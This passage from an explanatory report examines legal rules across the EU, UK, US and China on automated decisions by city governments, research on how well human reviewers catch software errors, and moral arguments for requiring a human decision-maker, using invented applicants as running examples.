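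The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough. If the agency wanted to keep information secret for business reasons, it had to show that information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her rights against the agency's.

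This explains the decision much better than the 136,000 lines of code that a journalist obtained from Trelleborg. Marta would learn that the program had counted two adults, and that with one adult, the household income would have been €1,400 and she would have qualified. She would see the error at once, and the GDPR lets people have wrong personal data corrected.

### What the EU has changed and what it is still negotiating

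In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The package would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would move Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions. In another paper, it warned that the looser necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, where those governments negotiate, because the text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

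The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The original Article 22 remains in force until those talks finish. The looser test would matter more to lenders and insurers than to cities, because cities rarely decide on benefits or fines under a contract.

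The EU has already amended its other relevant law, the AI Act of 2024. The act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. Systems that assign pupils to schools are also high-risk. A city that uses a high-risk system must have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. These people must be able to override its output or stop the system.

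The act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For benefits, it may be enough for a supervisor to monitor the system and be able to intervene, without reviewing every refusal.

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems already in use before the new date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. This grace period covers every copy of the same type and model, so a city that buys a program in 2029 could still benefit if the supplier had sold the same unchanged program to another city in 2027.

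Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a city uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that harms them. The city must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's online guide for organisations that use AI, this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

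It is less clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Agent Liability EU gives the date as 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the amendments don't change the dates of duties they don't address. They don't address Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so a city that gets a request before then could argue that none of its systems are legally high-risk yet.

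Marta's program may never fall under the AI Act. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Some systems built on written rules can still count as AI, because the July amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI. But a program that adds two incomes and compares the total with a limit is almost certainly excluded. The AI Act may therefore have little effect on most fully automated city decisions, although the GDPR applies to them regardless.

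### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion. The authority must also have no "margin of assessment", the freedom to judge how a vague term applies, as an examiner does when marking an essay. Vehicle registration law permits automation, so a local office's software can register a car without an official.

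This rule prevents software from making decisions that require an official to weigh a person's circumstances. But a decision that leaves no room for discretion can still be wrong. The income limit in Marta's case is fixed, and the program applied it correctly to a household that no longer existed. Similarly, the officials in Gothenburg were not free to choose straight-line distance, but their program used it.

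German law partly addresses such mistakes. An authority that uses automatic systems must consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automatic process wouldn't have found. Housing benefit falls under a separate code for social benefits, which imposes the same duty but has a different test for automation. Under that test, software may decide alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. If Marta writes on her form that her partner has moved out, she has given the city such a reason, and an automatic refusal that ignores it would be unlawful. If she leaves this out because she doesn't realise it matters, the refusal could be lawful until she objects.

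France allows fully automated administrative decisions more broadly but demands more openness. The city must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it, or the decision is void. It must also understand the program well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. The program may not use sensitive data, such as health records, so a French city couldn't automate a housing benefit that depends on the applicant's disability. If the person objects, the city may not use software alone to decide the objection.

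The French Constitutional Council added another limit in 2018, when it ruled on the law that introduced these conditions. An authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This rules out a system that keeps learning from new cases and changes how it treats applicants. A model that developers train once and then freeze may still be allowed, but the city would have to explain its results in detail. A program such as Marta's easily meets these requirements because anyone can follow the sum.

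In France, the refusal could be lawful if the letter mentions the algorithm. Marta could ask which data the program used and how they affected her result, and an official would have to consider her objection.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a council's duty to administer a benefit. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted.

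The safeguards apply to every significant automated decision. The council must tell Marta about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human step in. She could use these rights alongside the ordinary appeal to an independent tribunal. A case like hers could arise because British councils still pay housing benefit to some tenants, mainly pensioners.

The new British rules let software decide in more circumstances and define human involvement more clearly. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the data protection regulator's guidance on the old Article 22, described a solely automated process as one that is "totally automated" and excludes human influence on the outcome. Read literally, this would exempt a decision from the rule if a human contributed almost anything to it. The new Article 22A, *Automated individual decision-making*,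 covers any decision with "no meaningful human involvement". The act also lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, so a future minister could tighten or weaken the test.

### Notice and a hearing in American cities

Under the US Constitution, a state or city may not take away a person's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Property includes benefits that a person is already entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by welfare recipients in New York City, the Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped their payments, because someone with no other income might otherwise have nothing to live on while contesting the decision.

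This doesn't require an official to review every case beforehand. The city can send a notice and hold a hearing only if the recipient asks for one, provided it keeps paying in the meantime. The continued payments make this much safer for the recipient than ordinary review on objection.

The Court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. To decide how much process is due, the Court weighed three things:

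- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and effort.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need and that written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. As with the error rate for Dutch parking fines, the share of decisions reversed depended heavily on which cases they counted, and ranged from 3.3 per cent to 58.6 per cent. The higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed beyond the first reconsideration.

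The same weighing can show when prior review is worth the time it takes. Suppose Marta's city automatically refuses 1,000 people a year, 50 of them wrongly, and an official who spent half an hour on each refusal would catch 40 of the mistakes. The city would spend 500 hours, or 12.5 hours for each wrongly refused household it helped. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend keeping a family from falling behind on the rent. If only 5 refusals were wrong and the official caught 4, the city would spend 125 hours per household. A court might then accept a quick review after a household objects instead.

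Marta is in a weaker position than the New York recipients because she has never received the benefit. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether applicants have a constitutional right to a hearing, although some lower courts have found that they do when the law requires officials to pay everyone who qualifies. But other rules require a local housing authority that refuses someone a federal rent voucher to briefly state its reasons and offer an informal review. The reviewer can't be the person who made the decision or that person's subordinate. Under these rules, software could probably issue the first refusal, but Marta could then explain to a person that her partner had left.

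Due process claims can also challenge the software itself. Houston's school district used secret software to score its teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. The district had told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without re-running the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. The case was settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. Parents in Gothenburg faced a similar problem with school places, but the court there never saw the code.

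Some American cities want their own rules. In November 2026, councillors in Somerville, a city next to Boston, introduced a draft ordinance on the city's use of AI. *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026) reports that the ordinance would ban automated housing decisions and police reports written by AI. If it passed, it would forbid a refusal like Marta's, however simple the case and however easily she could appeal. Depending on how the final text defines a housing decision, the ban could also stop software from approving applicants who plainly qualify, which would make them wait needlessly.

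Other local proposals are less absolute. In Berkeley, California, a council proposal (City of Berkeley, 2025) would increase oversight with the level of risk. *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, a model policy from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, includes clear instructions for appealing to a human reviewer and a chance to correct inaccurate information. For Marta, these protections would be nearly as good as a ban, provided the appeal was quick.

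### China's rules on cameras and automated decisions

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, covers evidence from automatic devices such as traffic cameras. An authority must have the equipment checked for legality and technical quality, place it sensibly, mark it clearly and publish its location. It must also review the recordings, and can use one as evidence for a penalty only if it has been reviewed and is genuine, clear, complete and accurate.

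The authority must also inform people promptly and make it easy for them to look up the case and defend themselves. Without prompt notice, people can collect many fines before they learn of the first. In 2005, Du Baoliang, a vegetable seller in Beijing, discovered that he had collected 105 fines over several months from the same camera without receiving a single notice. Dutch residents also got several parking fines before the first letter arrived.

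Article 41 offers only narrow protection. It requires a review of the recording, but not of the decision. An official can confirm that a photo is sharp and shows the right number plate without asking why the driver stopped there. The article also applies only to penalties, so it wouldn't help Marta or the people whose health codes turned red.

Another Chinese law from 2021, the Personal Information Protection Law, is more relevant to Marta's case. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. As written, this is close to the European right. But the person has to invoke it after the decision, so the city may let its software refuse Marta first.

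### The gap left by a quick click

Suppose Marta's city worries that no law authorises its automatic refusals. It could stop them, ask the legislature for permission or add a person to the process. If it adds a person, the program might put each refusal in a queue, where an official clicks "confirm" after about three seconds. In Marta's case, the official sees the total of €3,500 but not whose income it includes.

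Clicking through 10,000 refusals a year takes a little over eight hours, while reviewing each case for half an hour would take 5,000 hours. A ban on fully automated decisions therefore gives cities a reason to add a nominal review, which doesn't help Marta and may leave her with fewer rights. If the decision is no longer solely automated, the city can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, so it doesn't have to provide the article's special safeguards or the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

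European regulators' 2018 guidelines state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a lender's reliance on a score can turn the score into the decision. By the same reasoning, a decision is probably still automated if an official almost always accepts the program's answer. But the case involved two separate companies, and the Court didn't say how often a reviewer has to disagree with the software for the review to be genuine.

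The click has different effects on the various rights in Marta's case:

| Rule | Does it still protect Marta after the click? |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes, if the click was a mere formality |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Yes, if the official's involvement was not meaningful |
| German rules on fully automated decisions | Probably not, because an official took part |
| French duty to disclose the use of an algorithm | Yes |
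| Article 86 of the AI Act | Yes, but only if the program is a high-risk AI system |
| American rights to a review or hearing | Yes |

The French, American and AI Act rights are harder to avoid because they don't depend on a decision being made without a person. A legislature could make the right to human review work the same way by giving everyone who is refused a benefit the right to put their case to an official with the power to change the result. It would then matter much less whether a person had approved the refusal.

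Where the law does depend on the quality of the review, Marta would find it hard to prove that hers was inadequate. Her letter may carry an official's name, but she can't see how long that official spent on her case. In Gothenburg, a parent couldn't disprove the city's account that officials had made the decisions, so the court accepted it. Marta would have a better argument under the GDPR, which requires organisations to show that they follow its principles. She could ask a court or the regulator to obtain the city's records of how long officials spent on each refusal, what they could see on their screens and how often they overruled the program. If they had confirmed all 10,000 refusals at three seconds each, the city would struggle to call the review meaningful. If they had spent half an hour on each and overturned only a few, the records alone wouldn't show whether the program was accurate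 or the officials had trusted it too much.

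## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Researchers can tell whether officials who rarely overrule a program trust it too much only by comparing each decision with the right answer. They have mostly done this in experiments with invented cases, but a software fault in one American county allowed a similar comparison with real cases. The studies' results differ widely, partly because the reviewers had different information and different kinds of mistakes to find.

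### Trusting software too much, too little or selectively

Early studies of automation bias, or trusting software too much, often involved pilots in computerised cockpits and distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. They make a commission error when they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when someone approves a parking fine for a car that is plainly the wrong model.

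People can also trust software too little, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have discussed this "algorithm aversion" mostly in connection with forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested. Researchers have studied automation bias mostly in tasks that have a right answer, such as diagnosing a fault.

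Selective adherence means following the software's advice when it fits one's prejudices. One series of experiments tested for it by asking people to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, who may have been unusually careful because they took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits.

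### Professionals with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether people would correct software they knew to be discriminatory. They worked with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

The researchers had 528 people do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if to hire them or lend them money. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair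 model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and paid the professionals more if the person they chose did well.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

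Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion. People can resist a biased model in many cases and still produce biased results, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

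The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The paper concludes that people followed the generic model more often when its output matched their preferences, but its analysis found that those preferences influenced people's choices just as much without any model.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) took the experiment to mean that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. A University of Washington experiment on hiring suggests the same. Participants often followed a racially biased AI instead of correcting it, according to HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* Both experiments involved hiring or lending, where decision-makers usually have wide discretion. An official who has to apply a written rule may recognise a mistake more easily.

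### Caseworkers with language models

Two American trials published in 2026 tested language models with people who handle benefits. In Los Angeles, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients, and some of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestions. Most of the 125 probably worked for non-profit organisations, not the city. Nava, which built the chatbot, based the questions on real experiences. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions.

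*LLMs in social services* (2026) found that incorrect chatbot suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on easy questions, which many caseworkers could presumably have answered correctly on their own. They also failed to make full use of good advice. Their accuracy levelled off as the chatbot's continued to improve, which the paper calls the "AI underreliance plateau".

The other trial took place in Colorado's unemployment benefits agency. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, gave eight officials a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Each official worked on real past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the model. Members of the agency's quality team then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

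All eight officials found the model useful, and half thought it saved them time. The measured saving averaged four seconds per case, well within the range of chance, and the quality team saw no overall improvement in the drafts. A satisfaction survey alone would have made the model look much better than it was.

The officials' unaided drafts were also much better than the ones the agency had originally sent. The quality team preferred the trial drafts in 56 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time or taken more care because researchers were watching. If time was the main reason, giving staff fewer cases might help as much as giving them a model.

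The researchers used a small open model, a version of Llama 3, because the trial was small and Colorado wanted to keep claimants' data on its own computers. The model was far weaker than the best ones available by late 2026. A better model might have produced better drafts, but the officials would still have had to decide which of its suggestions to keep.

### What happens at work

Experiments can measure mistakes precisely, but participants know that nobody will lose their benefits over a bad answer. Evidence from real offices doesn't have this problem, but it is usually harder to interpret. Staff at Polish job centres, for example, very rarely changed the profile that a computer had given an unemployed person. This became a well-known case of automation bias, but the staff may simply have agreed with the profiles.

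In Denmark, a tool called Asta assessed how likely newly unemployed people were to remain out of work. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, 2023) uses a report on caseworkers' experiences with Asta to examine how such tools affect legal reasoning. Danish officials must be able to explain their decisions, but these tools put the output before the reasons. A caseworker may therefore have a risk assessment, even a correct one, and still be unable to justify acting on it.

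In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool's answer with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and few simply deferred to it. The interviews suggest that officials don't always approve what the tool recommends, but people may not notice when a tool has changed their mind.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

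Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, accidentally provided a much better test. Staff at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as past contact with welfare services and the courts. For the highest-risk cases the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

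The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of other values. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the staff's decisions. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

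The staff did pay attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases it would have put in the top group, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they often recognised when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and only about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low and 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the staff had spotted real problems.

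Staff were less good at catching false alarms. They still investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the tool had marked "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all "mandatory" cases.

"Mistaken" here means only that the tool would have given a different score with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the study can't show how often staff noticed such errors.

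De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which still showed the correct data. These sources did not share the tool's fault, whereas a Dutch officer who reviews a parking fine remotely may have only the photos that the camera car took. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The researchers could not test these explanations separately.

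### What the Dallas figures leave out

Dallas, Texas, has a more recent system that depends on human review. In December 2025 the city council approved a contract worth about $2.56 million to put 100 cameras on 50 trucks that collect branches and bulky waste. According to *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026), software searches the photos for problems such as dumped rubbish and graffiti and gives flagged properties a "blight score" from 1 to 4. City employees then look at the photos and decide whether to send the owner a courtesy notice. If the problem continues, an inspector may visit, and the city may eventually issue a citation.

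By 1 September 2026 the cameras had flagged more than 21,000 properties, and the city had sent about 1,800 notices after staff review. The rejection rate can't be calculated from these totals because they don't include the number of flags staff reviewed. If staff reviewed all 21,000, they rejected 91 per cent, which would make them very strict. If they reviewed only the 2,000 with the highest scores, they rejected 10 per cent and might have been approving flags with little scrutiny.

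Even if staff did reject most of the flags, the software may not have been wrong. Staff may have decided that an overgrown garden broke a city rule but didn't justify a letter, or found that the owner had already fixed the problem.

In Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, Dallas's chief data officer, Brita Andercheck, recalls her team asking at the start how the city would ever have enough officers to examine everything the cameras found. She also says that about 80 per cent of owners comply after a letter. Letters are therefore a cheap way to tidy up a neighbourhood, but the compliance rate doesn't show how often they are correct, because some owners will cut their grass to avoid trouble even if it was already short enough.

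Dallas could measure the quality of its review by sending inspectors to a random sample of properties that got a notice and another sample that staff had cleared. It would also need to publish how many flags were still awaiting review. Dallas would then know whether its reviewers were strict or careless. To find violations the cameras had missed, inspectors would also have to visit properties that the software had never flagged.

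### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments rely on human oversight without checking that it works. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can override the software, understand it and consider all the relevant facts.

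Green first objects that people generally can't do what these policies expect. In London, for example, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk-score recommendations, but they tend to do so by detaining people recommended for release. Explanations don't reliably help either. In several studies Green cites, they made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

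The second objection is that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, by reassuring politicians and the public that a faulty system is safe to use and by shifting blame from those who chose the system to the person overseeing it. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation, although by his own account the technology was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the police leaders and companies that had introduced the technology were mainly responsible.

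He proposes requiring an agency to justify the software in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the software only if it was approved. Software could make most decisions where it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone.

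The Allegheny study is the clearest evidence against the first objection. Green mentions it but gives more weight to the many studies that found poor oversight. A good number of those asked people to improve on a forecast, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and it is very hard to know when a forecast is wrong. Many mistakes in city decisions are much easier to check. Nora's late wages are on her payslip, and a map shows that a child in Gothenburg would have to cross a river to reach school. Findings about judges and risk scores may therefore underestimate how well an official who can look up the facts would catch mistakes.

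People can also contribute in ways other than catching mistakes. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly chose whether managers or an algorithm would assign cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Using the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The experiment was about dividing up work, not reviewing decisions, but it shows that removing human discretion can hurt performance.

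Green's second objection is harder to answer, because even good reviewers can make a bad system, such as Rotterdam's risk score, look acceptable. But this is a reason to assess the system as well as the reviewers, and Green rejects simply removing the human check. His alternative has a similar weakness, because a council can approve a long technical report without understanding it, just as an official can click "confirm" after three seconds.

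### How much a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a city's software flags 1,000 households for a fine, and 100 of the flags are wrong. A hurried reviewer spends one minute on each case and catches 20 per cent of the errors. A careful reviewer spends 20 minutes and catches 80 per cent. Both also wrongly clear 5 per cent of the 900 households that deserve a fine.

| | No reviewer | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
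|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fines prevented | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong fines sent | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Deserved fines dropped | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 125 | 65 |
| Staff time | 0 hours | 17 hours | 333 hours |

The hurried reviewer prevents 20 wrong fines but mistakenly drops 45 correct ones, which increases the total number of mistakes. This is an improvement only if the city considers a wrong fine more than 2.25 times as bad as a mistakenly dropped one. A city could decide either way for a €50 fine, but preventing a wrongful decision should count for much more when the decision would stop someone's rent money.

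The careful reviewer prevents 60 more wrong fines but needs 316 more hours, or just over five hours for each additional fine prevented. A city could reduce this time by selecting the cases most likely to contain errors. If it could identify 300 cases that contained 70 of the 100 errors, the careful reviewer would catch 56 of them in 100 hours. This selection is difficult because the software may give its highest confidence ratings to cases where its data are wrong, as it did in Nora's case.

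Better software also makes the reviewer's job harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the careful reviewer would prevent 8 wrong fines but also drop about 50 deserved ones. Then the city might do better to check a sample of the fines and make it easy to object, unless a single wrong decision could do serious harm.

### What helps reviewers find mistakes

Reviewers need at least enough time, information and authority to conduct a real review, and the Allegheny case suggests that the information should come from a source other than the software.

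Having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer can also help. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Green considers it promising but doubts that better design or training can eliminate automation bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists it among the main ways to reduce overreliance, along with showing how certain the model is. A certainty figure is useful only if it is accurate, and a program that applies a rule to a wrong address can still report high certainty. Deciding first takes longer, so a city might reserve it for refusals and large penalties.

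Explanations need more caution. Showing an official which facts led to a refusal can help them find an incorrect fact, but it can also make a bad decision more persuasive. Staff in Allegheny did fairly well with only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing staff the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

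Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they got too little feedback to know whether they or the AI had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it. The researchers recommend regularly checking overrides for bias. A city that looks only at how often its staff disagree with the software could reward overrides that favour people like the reviewer.

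The fault in Allegheny also suggests a test that any city could run deliberately. Staff could slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and make sure that no real letters went out. If the reviewers caught 16 out of 20, the city would have some evidence that its review worked, and if they caught only 4, it would learn of the problem before sending out more decisions.

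## The moral arguments for and against requiring a human

People might object to letting a program decide on their benefits without human review, even if it made fewer mistakes than any reviewer. Some of their reasons concern facts that only a person would notice, and others concern how a city should treat people even when its decision is correct.

People who demand a human may also want different things. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, describes a right to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automation beforehand, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. Nora, the invented applicant, was refused a heating allowance because her wages came late. An argument can justify letting her contest that refusal without justifying a ban on the software that issued it.

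### Someone must be able to make an exception

The most familiar argument starts from the limits of rules:

1. A city owes each person a decision that takes account of the circumstances that matter in their case.
2. Nobody can list all those circumstances in advance.
3. A program considers only what its designers or its training data included.
4. So a human must be able to depart from the program's answer.

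In *Liberalism and Automated Injustice*, Lee-Stronach treats leaving out relevant considerations as a distinct kind of injustice, which can occur even if the data are accurate and the program runs perfectly. Nora's refusal fits this description.

The law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that lawmakers often choose a fixed rule to exclude other considerations. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour leaves nothing to discuss, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably. If the heating allowance is only for people who received less than €1,500 last month, Nora's late wages are legally irrelevant and an official would have to refuse her too. If the rule is bad, Huq would rather improve it for everyone than help only the few people who complain.

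This objection works only if the rule leaves no room for interpretation. Nora's rule leaves some, because it doesn't define "monthly income". If lawmakers had left none, she would first need a hardship clause. Improving the rule may also take longer than the winter, and in the meantime individual cases can show the city what to improve. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system.

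Individual consideration can also mean relying on evidence about this particular person. Suppose 95 per cent of the drivers parked in one street haven't paid. A city that fined every driver there would be right 95 per cent of the time, more often than the Dutch camera cars are. The fines would still be outrageous, because drivers would get them whether or not they had paid.

Huq discusses evidence of this kind and concludes that penalties based on it fail to deter people, because their own conduct doesn't affect the outcome. But he doesn't think this supports a right to a human decision. A program can check whether a particular car has paid, and an official can rely on a statistical hunch. He is right about that, though deterrence seems to be only part of the problem. The driver who paid did everything the city asked and is punished anyway. Cities should therefore need evidence about the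 particular case to issue a fine, whether an official or a program makes the decision.

### Someone must give reasons and answer questions

The second argument is about justification:

1. A city that refuses or penalises someone owes that person a justification.
2. A justification connects the law to the facts of the case in terms that the person can understand and dispute.
3. To dispute it properly, the person needs someone who can answer questions and reconsider if the answers turn out to be poor.
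4. A program can't do this, so a human must.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues on democratic grounds that people need to be able to see that public institutions treat them as equals, because people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests. An unexplained refusal doesn't let them see this, even if the decision is correct.

Huq replies that governments constantly act without giving reasons, as when police stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court turns down appeals. (Sweden's highest administrative court also gave no explanation when it turned down the appeal of the parent who sued Gothenburg.) He also thinks programs do contain reasons, which people supplied when they chose the data and the objective. Officials' reasons are also hard to check, because nobody can inspect another person's thoughts, and an official may give a respectable reason for a decision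 that came from dislike.

Unexplained decisions are common, but that is weak evidence that they are acceptable, especially when someone's heating depends on the outcome. The designers' explanation, "We use last month's income because the tax register has it," also covers only why the city adopted the rule, while Nora wants to know why wages from an earlier month should count against her now.

Huq's comparison with officials is harder to answer. A rule-based program can print the exact condition that Nora failed, while some officials would tell her less. The argument for requiring a human depends on how well programs can answer her follow-up questions.

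### Someone who could be judged in turn

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted a defence of human judgement that would still hold once machines outperformed experts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way.
2. A human judge could one day be in the other person's position, but a program could not.
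3. So a human should do the judging.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn, a condition they call "role-reversibility". Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could be a defendant next year, which encourages jurors to think "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes the verdict something citizens impose on themselves as a group. They would accept robot jurors once the legal system has robot defendants.

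In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), the two argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes mercy from justice, which gives people what they deserve. Mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it.

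In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) answers that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. For example, one reason to want judges to live under the law they apply is that they might otherwise be careless with other people's freedom, but a program has no privileges to protect and gains nothing from being harsh. Role-reversibility could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for machines.

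Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that equal standing between judge and judged matters in itself. No experiment could settle that disagreement. But their argument is much more persuasive for a jury that may condemn someone than for an official who checks an income against a limit. The official hardly judges the person, and many officials with secure jobs will never need a heating allowance themselves.

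Having a human who is subject to the same treatment isn't enough either, if that person can't change the decision. The guards in Hangzhou needed a green health code just like the people they stopped, and any guard's code could have turned red the next day. They might well have sympathised with people whose codes were red, but they had no power to change them.

### Someone must answer for the result

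The argument from responsibility has the shortest route to its conclusion:

1. When a city wrongs someone, somebody should have to explain what happened, put it right and accept the consequences.
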